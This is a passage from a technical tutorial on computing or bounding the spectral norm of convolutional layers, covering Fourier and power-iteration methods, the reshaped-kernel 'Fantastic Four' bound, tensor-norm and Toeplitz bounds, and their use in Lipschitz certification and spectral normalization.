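The procedure takes two lines of Python with NumPy. Sedghi and colleagues checked its output against a full decomposition of J on layers small enough to allow one. With m input and m output channels, they estimate that it takes about n²m²(m + log n) operations, compared with n⁶m³ for decomposing J directly. For m = 64, n = 32 and a base-2 logarithm, that is about 290 million operations instead of 280 trillion, or roughly a million times fewer. Computing all the singular values takes about eight times as many operations as convolving a single image with a 3 × 3 filter, which takes about 38 million.

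When the weights are real, the matrices at ω and −ω are complex conjugates and so have the same singular values, which is why 2.760 and 2.320 each occurred twice above. We therefore need to examine only about half of the frequencies.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the same decomposition to prove that the singular values of a layer with random weights lie in a fixed interval with probability at least 0.99. The proof bounds the failure probability at each frequency by 0.01 divided by the number of positions. There are no more frequencies than positions, so these probabilities add up to at most 0.01.

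### The norm depends on the image size

The kernel determines the matrix-valued function G(ω) of a continuous frequency, and the image size determines which frequencies are allowed. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (Yi, 2020) describes the blocks of a circular layer as samples of this function on a uniform grid with spacing 2π/n. The same kernel can therefore have different norms on images of different sizes.

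For the running filter, |G(ω)| peaks at ω = 90°, where it equals 2√2 ≈ 2.828. This frequency is on the grid only when n is a multiple of four.

| Row length n | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 2.828 | 2.760 | 2.646 | 2.793 | 2.828 | 2.807 | 2.760 |

The norm can rise or fall as n increases. Doubling n cannot lower it, because the finer grid contains every frequency of the coarser one, but a smaller increase can. This matters if a network accepts images of several sizes. The exact norm for n = 6 is 6.5% too low at n = 8. For ten such layers in a row, the product of the norms would be too low by a factor of (8/7)⁵ ≈ 1.95, and the certified radii would be almost twice as large as the product bound justifies.

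The supremum of ‖G(ω)‖₂ over all frequencies, on the grid or off it, depends only on the kernel and is at least as large as the norm for every image size n. It is also the smallest bound that holds for circular layers of every size, because G is continuous and the grid becomes finer as n grows, so the norm comes arbitrarily close to the supremum. For the running filter, the gap is already less than 0.0002 at n = 101.

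The supremum is harder to compute than the norm for a fixed n. The running filter has a simple formula, but for a kernel with many channels we would have to search a continuous range of frequency pairs. Padding the kernel to several times the image size and transforming it gives a finer grid, but the maximum on that grid may still be slightly below the supremum.

### Power iteration without the matrix

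Power iteration needs only two operations, multiplication by J and multiplication by its transpose Jᵀ. Multiplying by J applies the layer. Multiplying by Jᵀ is also a convolution, and we get its kernel by swapping the input and output channels and rotating each h × w filter by 180 degrees. Rotating the filter in the running example gives [−1, 2, 1].

Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers*, use this to control the norms of networks that remove noise from images. They keep two arrays for each layer: V, with the shape of the layer's input, and U, with the shape of its output. One round of the method is

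$$V\leftarrow\frac{J^{\top}U}{\|J^{\top}U\|_2},\qquad U\leftarrow\frac{JV}{\|JV\|_2},\qquad \sigma=\langle U,\,JV\rangle ,$$

where ⟨U, JV⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each full round multiplies the part of V along every singular direction by the square of its singular value and then rescales the total to length 1. The part along the largest singular value grows relative to the others until it dominates.

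With the running filter and the starting vector V = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the initial stretch is √6 ≈ 2.449. The next three rounds give 2.575, 2.661 and 2.709. After ten rounds the estimate is 2.7597, still just below the true value of 2.7601.

This method works for any linear layer as long as we can apply both the layer and its transpose, so unlike the Fourier method, it does not require circular padding. Ryu and colleagues used it with zero padding. It also needs little memory, since U and V are only as large as the layer's input and output for one image.

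Ryu and colleagues wanted the norm of J itself because their theory required a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They first tried the common shortcut of dividing the weights by the norm of the reshaped kernel. The four layers of a small network trained this way had true norms of 3.01, 2.96, 2.82 and 1.31, so the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant was about 33.

Like Tsuzuku and colleagues, they ran only one round per training step and carried U and V over to the next step. With batches of 128 images, training a 17-layer network took 5.17 hours instead of 4.08 on one graphics card, an increase of 27%.

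### Operation counts and measured times

If we want only the norm, we can also speed up the Fourier method by running power iteration on each of the n² small matrices instead of computing all their singular values. Singla and Feizi compare this version with convolutional power iteration and with their own upper bound, which does not depend on the image size. The last column applies their formulas to a 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 kernel on a 56 × 56 image.

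| Method | Operations per pass | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier matrices with power iteration | n²·c_out·c_in | 12.8 million |
| Convolutional power iteration | n²·hw·c_out·c_in | 115.6 million |
| Bound that ignores n | hw·c_out·c_in | 36,864 |

Singla and Feizi found the Fourier method slower than convolutional power iteration, although by this count it should be nine times faster for a 3 × 3 kernel. They timed all three methods on the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet, using one graphics card and TensorFlow. The table below gives the times in seconds for the first layer of each kernel size, and the totals cover all 17 layers in their comparison.

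| Kernel | Fourier | Convolutional | Bound that ignores n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 8.46 | 0.04 | 0.033 |
| 128 × 128 × 3 × 3 | 8.98 | 0.08 | 0.033 |
| 256 × 256 × 3 × 3 | 13.1 | 0.26 | 0.033 |
| 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 | 15.7 | 1.04 | 0.033 |
| All 17 layers | 159 | 5.0 | 0.53 |

The Fourier method was slower in every layer, by a factor of 10 to about 300. The operation counts leave out the Fourier transform and treat all operations as equally fast. Graphics cards and their libraries are highly optimised for ordinary convolutions, and probably much less so for iterating on thousands of small complex matrices. The times for convolutional power iteration don't follow the counts either. In a standard ResNet-18, the image's side length halves each time the number of channels doubles, so the four square 3 × 3 kernels in the table should all need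 the same number of operations. Yet the measured time grows from 0.04 to 1.04 seconds.

These figures describe particular implementations from 2019, so they do not support a general ranking of the two exact methods. Sedghi and colleagues had found the Fourier method competitive. When they recomputed and capped all the singular values at every training step, 10,000 batches took 11,004 seconds with the Fourier method and 14,490 seconds with the reshaped kernel. They suggest that the Fourier method gained from doing its many small decompositions in parallel. The advantage of ignoring n is easier to trust, because it appears in both the counts and the times. But it was small for the 64-channel layers, where convolutional power iteration took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds and gave the norm rather than a looser bound.

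Training may also require the gradient of the norm, the rate at which it changes with each weight. Singla and Feizi consider this a weakness of both exact methods. If u and v are the singular vectors for the largest singular value, the gradient with respect to J is the matrix uvᵀ. It assigns non-zero values to entries of J that must stay zero, and different values to entries that share a weight. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to each weight is the sum of the entries of uvᵀ at the places where that weight occurs in J. For the running filter on five numbers, the three sums are 0.879, 0.725 and −0.432. Multiplying them by the weights 1, 2 and −1 and adding gives 2.760, which is the norm, as expected because the norm doubles when all the weights double. Computing the gradient this way requires first computing image-sized singular vectors.

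### Storing the layer as Fourier coefficients

If a layer's weights are already Fourier coefficients, computing its norm doesn't require transforming the kernel. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) builds layers of this kind. A one-dimensional layer transforms its input, multiplies each frequency by a learned complex number and transforms the result back. Its matrix is circulant, meaning it has the same pattern of shifted rows as the running filter's matrix. Its spectral norm is the largest absolute value among the learned numbers.

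Because of conjugate symmetry, we again need to store only about half of the coefficients, which means three for a row of five numbers. For the running filter, their absolute values are 2, 2.760 and 2.320, so the norm is 2.760, the largest of the three. In a layer with several channels, each frequency has a matrix instead of a single number. We still have to compute the norm of every matrix, but we no longer need to transform the kernel first. The result is exact for the layer in use because these layers do wrap around.

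This method requires a different kind of layer. Choosing all the coefficients freely gives a filter as large as the image. For a 32 × 32 image, each pair of channels then needs 1,024 real parameters, compared with 9 for a 3 × 3 filter and more than a million for a fully connected map. Margaryan and Hamelryck reduce the number by keeping only low frequencies, and they use the layers mainly to replace fully connected ones.

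In one experiment, Margaryan and Hamelryck placed circulant layers on top of a fixed network that converts CIFAR-10 images into features. These layers matched the accuracy of fully connected ones with about a third of the parameters, and had much smaller Lipschitz bounds and larger certified radii. But the radii apply to changes in the features, and covering changes to the pixels would also require a bound on the fixed network's Lipschitz constant. They describe their certificates as geometric diagnostics and not as robustness guarantees.

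## How does rearranging the kernel give a bound that ignores image size?

The exact methods depend on the image size n. The Fourier method processes n² frequencies, and power iteration works with image-sized arrays. The kernel is much smaller and stays the same for every image size, so a norm computed from the kernel alone doesn't depend on n. Researchers first computed such a norm by rearranging the kernel's weights in a way that gives only a lower bound on the layer's norm. Multiplying this lower bound by √(hw), the square root of the number of positions in the filter's patch, gives a proven upper bound. Three other arrangements of the same weights also give upper bounds, some of which are often tighter.

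### The shortcut

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, wanted to penalise large spectral norms during training. They used the norm of the weight matrix for a fully connected layer. For a convolutional layer, they ran power iteration on the flattened kernel described earlier, which has c_out rows and h·w·c_in columns because each output value depends on h·w·c_in input values.

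Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, used the same matrix for a different purpose. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Dividing the weights of each discriminator layer by the layer's estimated norm at every training step made training more stable. The shortcut spread as this method became popular.

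The flattened kernel, which we will call T, describes what the layer does at a single position. If x_p is the patch of the input that the filter covers at position p, written as a column of h·w·c_in numbers, the output at p is Tx_p. The norm of T is therefore the largest stretch from one patch to one output position. The norm of the layer is the largest stretch from the whole image to the whole output, which is a different quantity because the patches overlap.

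### Why the shortcut cannot be too high

T is the submatrix of the Jacobian J formed by the rows for one output position and the columns for the patch that this position uses. For the running filter, the first row of J is (1, 2, −1, 0, 0), and its first three entries are the flattened kernel.

T is the layer's matrix with some rows and columns removed, so its spectral norm cannot exceed the layer's. Suppose the input is zero outside one patch and, inside that patch, points in the direction T stretches most. The output at the patch's own position is ‖T‖₂ times as long as the input, and the outputs at other positions can only add to the total length. For the running filter, this input is (1, 2, −1, 0, 0), with length √6, and the output is (6, 0, −1, −1, 0). The first output alone gives a stretch of 6/√6 ≈ 2.449, which is the shortcut's value. All five outputs together give √38/√6 ≈ 2.517. The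 true norm for a row of five is 2.760.

The argument holds only when the image is at least as large as the filter. On a circular row of two numbers, the running filter computes x₁ + 2x₂ − x₁ = 2x₂ for the first output and 2x₁ for the second, so the layer's norm is 2. The shortcut still gives 2.449, which is too high. The weights 1 and −1 multiply the same input and cancel, so T is no longer part of J.

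### An upper bound from counting patches

How far below the true norm can the shortcut be? The squared length of the output is the sum of the squared lengths at all positions, so

$$\|Jx\|_2^2=\sum_p\|Tx_p\|_2^2\;\le\;\|T\|_2^2\sum_p\|x_p\|_2^2=\|T\|_2^2\;hw\;\|x\|_2^2 .$$

The last step counts how often each pixel appears. With circular padding and stride 1, every pixel lies in exactly hw patches, so the squared lengths of the patches add up to hw times the squared length of the image. Taking square roots and adding the inequality from the submatrix argument, we get

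$$\|T\|_2\;\le\;\|J\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{hw}\,\|T\|_2 .$$

The shortcut is therefore too low by a factor of at most 3 for a 3 × 3 kernel and at most 7 for a 7 × 7 kernel.

In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues stated a two-sided inequality whose upper bound has this form, the shortcut times a constant that depends on the filter size. Singla and Feizi later described their own work as, to their knowledge, the first to prove such a bound. The constant in Tsuzuku and colleagues' inequality is the square root of the largest number of patches that any input value belongs to, and their proof uses the same count. They credit an earlier, looser version to Cisse and colleagues. Singla and Feizi's main addition is the other three arrangements.

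### Four arrangements of the same weights

The four arrangements differ only in how they put together the kernel's hw blocks K_{:,:,k,l}, one for each position of the patch. For a 2 × 2 patch with blocks A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row, they are

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\C&D\end{pmatrix},\quad S=\begin{pmatrix}A&C\\B&D\end{pmatrix},\quad T=\begin{pmatrix}A&B&C&D\end{pmatrix},\quad U=\begin{pmatrix}A\\B\\C\\D\end{pmatrix}.$$

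R keeps the blocks where they are in the patch. S swaps the patch's rows and columns but leaves each block as it is, so S is not the transpose of R. T puts all the blocks side by side, and U stacks them. The table gives the sizes in general and for the 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 kernel in the first layer of ResNet-18.

| Matrix | Size | First layer of ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| R | h·c_out × w·c_in | 448 × 21 |
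| S | w·c_out × h·c_in | 448 × 21 |
| T | c_out × hw·c_in | 64 × 147 |
| U | hw·c_out × c_in | 3,136 × 3 |

Each matrix in the last column has the same 9,408 entries, one for every weight in the kernel, and the image size appears nowhere. Singla and Feizi prove that, for circular padding and stride 1,

$$\|J\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{hw}\;\min\big(\|R\|_2,\ \|S\|_2,\ \|T\|_2,\ \|U\|_2\big).$$

This is the reshaped-kernel bound, also called the "Fantastic Four" bound after the title of the paper that introduced it. Yi later derived the R and S parts for convolutions that do not wrap around.

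### The proof for R

We already know that ‖J‖₂ is the largest norm of the frequency matrices

$$G(\omega)=\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\sum_{l=0}^{w-1}e^{i\omega_1k}\,e^{i\omega_2l}\,K_{:,:,k,l}.$$

It is therefore enough to find one number that is at least ‖G(ω)‖₂ for every ω. The factors e^{iω₁k} and e^{iω₂l} are called phases: complex numbers of absolute value 1. The first depends only on the row k of the patch and the second only on the column l, which matches the layout of R. Let I stand for an identity matrix, and define

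$$P=\begin{pmatrix}I&e^{i\omega_1}I&\cdots&e^{i\omega_1(h-1)}I\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}I\\e^{i\omega_2}I\\\vdots\\e^{i\omega_2(w-1)}I\end{pmatrix}.$$

The identity blocks in P have size c_out × c_out and those in Q have size c_in × c_in. Multiplying R by P on the left multiplies row k of blocks by e^{iω₁k} and adds the rows together. Multiplying by Q on the right does the same for the columns with e^{iω₂l}. The result is the double sum above, so

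$$G(\omega)=P\,R\,Q .$$

Only the norms of P and Q are still missing. Q turns a vector v into w copies of v, each multiplied by a phase. A phase does not change a vector's length, so the squared length of Qv is w times that of v, and ‖Q‖₂ = √w. The conjugate transpose of P works in the same way with h copies, and a matrix has the same norm as its conjugate transpose, so ‖P‖₂ = √h. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and therefore

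$$\|G(\omega)\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt h\;\|R\|_2\;\sqrt w=\sqrt{hw}\,\|R\|_2 .$$

The inequality holds at every frequency ω, on the grid or off it, and its right-hand side doesn't depend on ω. The same bound therefore covers every image size. It also bounds the supremum over continuous frequencies without a search.

The other three cases need only small changes:

- For S, put the phases for the patch's columns on the left and those for its rows on the right, so that the two factors are √w and √h.
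- For T, put all hw products of phases in one tall matrix on the right, with norm √(hw), and nothing on the left.
- For U, put them all in one wide matrix on the left, again with norm √(hw).

The proof also shows when the bound loses accuracy. Every output of Q consists of w copies of one vector that differ only by a phase. If R stretches a vector of another form most, PRQ never reaches the full norm of R. The running filter has this problem because its flattened kernel [1, 2, −1] stretches the direction (1, 2, −1) most, while the wave's three entries have equal absolute value.

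### A lower bound from the same four matrices

Like T, the matrices R, S and U are parts of J. An output at position (r, s) uses the input at (r + k, s + l) with weights K_{:,:,k,l}, so we can find each matrix by choosing suitable outputs and inputs. For U, we take the input at (0, 0) and all the outputs that use it. For R, we take the h outputs at (−k, 0) and the w inputs at (0, l), wrapping around the edge where necessary. Input (0, l) is k rows and l columns away from output (−k, 0), so the weights connecting them are K_{:,:,k,l}, the block in row k and column l of R. For S, we take the outputs at (0, −l) and the inputs at (k, 0).

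If the filter fits inside the image, the norm therefore lies between two numbers that we can compute from the kernel alone:

$$\max\big(\|R\|_2,\|S\|_2,\|T\|_2,\|U\|_2\big)\;\le\;\|J\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{hw}\,\min\big(\|R\|_2,\|S\|_2,\|T\|_2,\|U\|_2\big).$$

Singla and Feizi state only the upper bound. The lower bound is useful because it limits how loose the upper bound can be, even when the true norm is unknown. For the first layer of ResNet-18, dividing their published bounds by √49 = 7 gives the norms of the four matrices.

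| | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the matrix (lower bound) | 6.76 | 6.62 | 4.13 | 11.04 |
| Seven times the norm (upper bound) | 47.29 | 46.37 | 28.89 | 77.31 |

The true norm must lie between 11.04 and 28.89, so the upper bound is at most 28.89/11.04 ≈ 2.6 times the true norm. The true norm is 15.92, which makes the actual ratio 1.81. A matrix with a smaller norm gives a tighter upper bound but a looser lower bound. T has the smallest norm of the four matrices here, so it gives the best upper bound but is the worst direct estimate of the layer's norm.

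### Small kernels

The table lists a few kernels that are small enough to check by hand. The third column gives the largest norm the layer can have at any image size, and the last four columns give √(hw) times the norm of each matrix.

| Kernel | Shortcut | Largest norm | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running filter [1, 2, −1] | 2.449 | 2.828 | 4.243 | 4.243 | 4.243 | 4.243 |
| 3 × 3, all ones | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
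| 3 × 3, ones on the diagonal | 1.732 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.196 | 5.196 |
| 3 × 3, a single one | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The running filter has one channel and one row, so each of the four matrices is a single row or column containing the same three weights. Each has norm √6, and the bound is √3 × √6 = √18 ≈ 4.243. This is exactly 1.5 times the largest possible norm, while the shortcut is about 13% below that norm. The earlier bound of 4, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, is slightly tighter and simpler.

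With a 3 × 3 kernel of ones, each output is the sum of nine pixels. The layer multiplies a constant image by nine, so its norm is 9. The matrix R is a 3 × 3 block of ones with norm 3, and T is a row of nine ones with norm √9 = 3. Multiplying any of the four matrix norms by √(hw) = 3 gives 9, so all four bounds are exact. The shortcut is too low by a factor of 3, the most that the two-sided inequality allows. Therefore, no constant smaller than √(hw) gives a valid upper bound for all kernels.

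The diagonal kernel shows why it helps to have several matrices. Each output is the sum of three pixels along a diagonal, and a constant image again gives the largest stretch, 3. R is the 3 × 3 identity matrix, with norm 1, so its bound is 3 × 1 = 3, which is exact. T is a row containing three ones and six zeros, with norm √3, so its bound is 3√3 ≈ 5.196, which is 73% too high.

With one input and one output channel, R never gives a worse bound than T. The norm of T is then its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and no matrix has a spectral norm above its Frobenius norm. In this case S is also the transpose of R and U is the transpose of T, so the four matrices give only two different values.

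The upper bound is loosest when the kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1. The layer then only shifts the image, so its norm is 1 and the shortcut is exact. All four matrices also have norm 1, but the factor √(hw), which is 3 here, makes all four bounds three times the true norm.

The four bounds can also improve on the sum of the kernel's absolute values. For the 2 × 2 kernel with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), that sum is 4, and T also gives 2 × 2 = 4. R takes account of the minus sign, so it has norm √2 and gives 2√2 ≈ 2.828. This is the true norm whenever n is a multiple of four, because at the frequency where both angles are 90° the kernel's transform is 1 + i + i + 1 = 2 + 2i, with absolute value 2√2.

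With several channels, R is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as T and U. An example is the earlier layer with two input channels and one output channel, which has filter [1, 1] on the first input and [1, −1] on the second. Its norm is 2. T is the row (1, 1, 1, −1), which has norm 2 and gives a bound of 2√2 ≈ 2.828. R is the same matrix as T because the patch has only one row, so it gives the same bound. U has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and norm √2, so its bound is √2 × √2 = 2, which is exact. The norm of T is also a lower bound on the layer's norm, so T and U together show that the layer's norm is 2 without our having to calculate any frequencies.

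If we swap the roles of inputs and outputs in this layer, the bound from T becomes exact and U gives a bound of 2.828. So no single matrix gives the best bound for every kernel. In Singla and Feizi's test of a trained ResNet-18, each of the four matrices gave the smallest bound for at least one layer.

### Kernels of size 1 × 1

Many networks also contain convolutions with a 1 × 1 kernel, which mix the channels at each pixel separately. Singla and Feizi prove that the reshaped-kernel bound is exact for every such kernel.

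With h = w = 1, the double sum for G(ω) has only one term, k = l = 0, and its phase is e⁰ = 1. Every frequency matrix is therefore the same c_out × c_in matrix, K_{:,:,0,0}. There is only one block to arrange, so R, S, T and U are all equal to this matrix too. The factor √(hw) is 1, and

$$\|J\|_2=\|R\|_2=\|S\|_2=\|T\|_2=\|U\|_2 .$$

We can also see this without frequencies. The layer applies one matrix to each pixel separately, so no patches overlap and no pixel counts twice. The shortcut is therefore exact here as well, for every image size.

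### Normalising with the shortcut or with the bound

For larger kernels, the difference between the shortcut and the bound matters when we use either to control a network. Miyato and colleagues argue that dividing every weight matrix by its norm keeps the discriminator's Lipschitz constant at or below 1, which is correct for fully connected layers. For convolutions, they acknowledge in a footnote that the norm depends on stride and padding, but say the answer differs only "by some predefined K".

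No fixed factor converts the shortcut value into the true norm, because the ratio between them depends on the weights. Only the ratio's range, from 1 to √(hw), is known in advance. A 3 × 3 kernel of ones and a 3 × 3 kernel with a single nonzero weight of 3 both have a shortcut value of 3, but the layers have norms of 9 and 3, so dividing by the shortcut leaves norms of 3 and 1. The four trained layers that Ryu and colleagues normalised with the shortcut also ended up with different norms.

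For GANs, this weakness was harmless and even helpful, because the shortcut happened to leave the weights at a scale that suited training. In *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (2020), Lin, Sekar and Fanti trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with the shortcut and with strict normalisation, which divides the weights by the norm of J. That norm stayed above the shortcut's value during training, so strict normalisation made the weights smaller. This shrank the discriminator's outputs and gradients and made the generated images worse. Multiplying the strictly normalised weights by 1.75 brought image quality and gradients close to those with the shortcut.

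Lin and colleagues then replaced the shortcut with the average of the norms of T and a second arrangement with c_in rows. The second arrangement is the transpose of U up to the order of its columns, so it has the same norm as U. Using the average raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10, a measure of the quality and variety of generated images, from 7.12 to 7.54. But when the filter fits inside the image, neither norm can exceed the layer's norm, so their average can't either. Dividing by the average therefore still doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1.

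A robustness certificate needs that guarantee. If we normalise ten layers with 3 × 3 kernels by the shortcut and then assume that each has norm 1, the product of their true norms could be as large as 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and the certified radii would be too large by the same factor. Dividing by the reshaped-kernel bound instead ensures that each layer's norm is at most 1, provided that we don't underestimate the norms of the four matrices. Assuming a norm of 1 can then only overestimate the true norm, which keeps the certificate valid, but the error can be just as large. If every kernel had a single non-zero weight, each layer would have norm 1/3, and the ten layers together would shrink every change to the input by a factor of 59,049.

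## Can a bound be tighter and still ignore image size?

The reshaped-kernel bound can be up to √(hw) times the layer's true norm. Part of that excess is avoidable, because the bound also covers how much the matrices R, S, T and U stretch vectors that no wave produces. Grishina and colleagues reduce the excess by keeping the kernel as a four-way array instead of flattening it into a matrix. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) instead evaluates the kernel's Fourier transform at a small, fixed set of frequencies. The amount of computation in both methods depends only on the kernel.

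### The norm of a four-way array

The spectral norm of a matrix A is also the largest value of |uᵀAv| over all unit vectors u and v. A kernel has four indices instead of two, so we multiply it by four vectors:

$$K(a,b,p,q)=\sum_{c,d,k,l}K_{c,d,k,l}\;a_c\,b_d\,p_k\,q_l .$$

The vector a has one entry per output channel, b one per input channel, p one per row of the patch and q one per column. The tensor norm ‖K‖_σ is the largest value of |K(a, b, p, q)| when all four are complex vectors of length 1. Grishina and colleagues prove that

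$$\|K\|_\sigma\;\le\;\|J\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{hw}\;\|K\|_\sigma .$$

The right-hand side is the tensor-norm bound. To prove it, collect the phases of a wave in two vectors, z₁ = (1, e^{iω₁}, …, e^{iω₁(h−1)}) and z₂ = (1, e^{iω₂}, …, e^{iω₂(w−1)}). Every entry has absolute value 1, so their lengths are √h and √w. For unit vectors a and b,

$$a^{\top}G(\omega)\,b=K(a,b,z_1,z_2)=\sqrt{hw}\;K\!\left(a,b,\tfrac{z_1}{\sqrt h},\tfrac{z_2}{\sqrt w}\right).$$

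The last expression contains four unit vectors, so its absolute value is at most √(hw)·‖K‖_σ. Maximizing the left side over a and b gives ‖G(ω)‖₂, so ‖G(ω)‖₂ ≤ √(hw)·‖K‖_σ at every frequency and for every image size. The only slack in this bound comes from letting p and q be any unit vectors, whereas a wave allows only those whose entries have equal size and steadily advancing phases.

For the lower bound, let v be the vector of all products b_d·p_k·q_l. Its length is the product of the lengths of b, p and q, which is 1, and K(a, b, p, q) = aᵀTv. So ‖K‖_σ is at most ‖T‖₂, which is at most ‖J‖₂ if the filter fits inside the image.

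The same regrouping shows why the tensor-norm bound is never looser than the reshaped-kernel bound. For R, put the products p_k·a_c into a vector on the left and q_l·b_d into one on the right. The norm of R is the maximum over all pairs of unit vectors, not only those built from such products, so it is at least ‖K‖_σ. The same argument applies to S and U. There are seven ways to split four indices into two groups, and the tensor norm is at most the norm of each resulting matrix, including three that Singla and Feizi do not use. The largest of the four matrix norms is, however, at least as good a lower bound on the layer's norm as ‖K‖_σ.

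With one input and one output channel, the tensor norm equals the norm of R, so nothing improves. The running filter still gets a bound of 4.243. To see a gain we need more channels. Take a one-dimensional layer with two input channels and two output channels. Its first output adds the second input to the first input one position further on, and its second output copies the first input:

$$K_{:,:,0,0}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_{:,:,0,1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G(\omega)=\begin{pmatrix}e^{i\omega}&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

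The norm of G(ω) is (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 at every frequency. All four reshaped matrices have norm √2, so the reshaped-kernel bound is √2 × √2 = 2, which is 24% too high. The tensor norm is 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, so the tensor-norm bound is √2 × 1.155 ≈ 1.633, which is less than 1% too high.

The proof also works for kernels with more spatial dimensions, such as those for video or medical scans. Grishina and colleagues replace √(hw) with the square root of the product of all the kernel's side lengths, so the factor for a 3 × 3 × 3 kernel is √27 ≈ 5.2.

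### Why the vectors must be complex

For a real matrix, real vectors are enough to find the spectral norm. For a real array with more than two indices they may not be, and Grishina and colleagues give a 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 kernel for which the difference is serious. Each of its weights depends only on how many of the four indices point to the second position: the weight is 2 for none or four, −2 for two, and 0 for one or three. The four blocks are

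$$K_{:,:,0,0}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix},\quad K_{:,:,0,1}=K_{:,:,1,0}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\-2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad K_{:,:,1,1}=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A real unit vector with two entries has the form (cos α, sin α). If the four vectors have angles α₁ to α₄, the sum K(a, b, p, q) simplifies to 2cos(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄), which is at most 2. With real vectors, the supposed bound is therefore √4 × 2 = 4.

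Now let all four vectors be (1, −i)/√2. The sum becomes 4. No choice gives more, because T has norm 4, so the tensor norm is 4 and the correct bound is 8. The layer reaches it. At the frequency where both angles are 270°,

$$G(\omega)=\begin{pmatrix}4&4i\\4i&-4\end{pmatrix},$$

which has norm 8. This frequency is on the grid whenever n is a multiple of four. The layer's weights are real, and so is the image that it stretches eightfold. A program that searched only real vectors would report half the true norm, and the certified radius would be twice as large as it should be.

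### One round of the higher-order power method

Grishina and colleagues compute the tensor norm with the higher-order power method, which extends power iteration to arrays with more than two indices. It improves one vector at a time. If b, p and q stay fixed, K(a, b, p, q) equals aᵀg, where

$$g_c=\sum_{d,k,l}K_{c,d,k,l}\;b_d\,p_k\,q_l .$$

The best unit vector a is the complex conjugate of g divided by its length, and the value is then ‖g‖₂. One round consists of four such updates:

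1. Compute g from b, p and q, and set a to its conjugate divided by its length.
2. Do the same for b, using the new a with p and q.
3. Update p, using a, b and q.
4. Update q, using a, b and p.

Each update picks the best vector given the other three, so the value never falls. For the two-channel layer above, p is the number 1, and we can use real vectors because all the weights are non-negative. If b and q start with equal entries, the value is 1.118 after updating a, 1.140 after b and 1.144 after q. Multiplying by √2 gives 1.617, slightly below the layer's norm of 1.618, so the method, like ordinary power iteration, can stop at a value too low to give a valid bound. A second round gives 1.631, close to the final 1.633.

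Each update takes about c_out·c_in·hw multiplications. For a 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 kernel, a round of four updates takes about 4 × 36,864 ≈ 147,000 complex multiplications, compared with 115.6 million operations for one pass of convolutional power iteration on a 56 × 56 image. The four vectors contain only 64 + 64 + 3 + 3 = 134 numbers. Weights change little between training steps, so each search can start from the previous vectors. Grishina and colleagues recommend several runs when there is no good starting point, because the method may converge to a local maximum.

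### The Toeplitz bound

Araujo and colleagues work with the separate entries of G(ω). The entry for output channel c and input channel d, f_cd(ω), is a trigonometric polynomial, which is a finite weighted sum of waves. If the layer has only one output channel, G(ω) is a single row, and its spectral norm is its length, the square root of Σ_d |f_{1d}(ω)|². The maximum of this length over all frequencies is the smallest bound that holds for every image size. For the running filter it is 2.828, a third less than the 4.243 given by both the reshaped kernel and the tensor norm.

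For a layer with several output channels, let J_c be the part of J that produces channel c. The squared length of the output is the sum over the channels, so

$$\|Jx\|_2^2=\sum_c\|J_cx\|_2^2\;\le\;\Big(\sum_c\|J_c\|_2^2\Big)\|x\|_2^2 .$$

Inserting the one-channel result for each J_c gives the bound that Araujo and colleagues call LipBound:

$$\|J\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{c}\;\max_{\omega}\;\sum_{d}|f_{cd}(\omega)|^2}\,.$$

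Araujo and colleagues derive the one-channel result from the theory of Toeplitz matrices, which have the same entry all along each diagonal. With zero padding, the matrix of a layer with one input and one output channel is made of Toeplitz blocks, and the blocks also repeat along the diagonals. A known theorem bounds the norm of a Toeplitz matrix by the largest absolute value of its trigonometric polynomial. They extend this theorem to these block matrices and then to stacks of them.

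### Finding the maximum by sampling

We still have to find the largest value over a continuous range of frequencies. For trigonometric polynomials in general this is NP-hard, but an image has only two frequencies and a small kernel gives a polynomial of low degree. Araujo and colleagues found that a plain grid search worked better than more sophisticated algorithms. The search evaluates the polynomial at S equally spaced angles in each direction, and a theorem by Pfister and Bresler limits how much it can miss between them:

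$$\max_{\omega}|f(\omega)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-2d/S}\;\max_{\text{grid}}|f(\omega)| .$$

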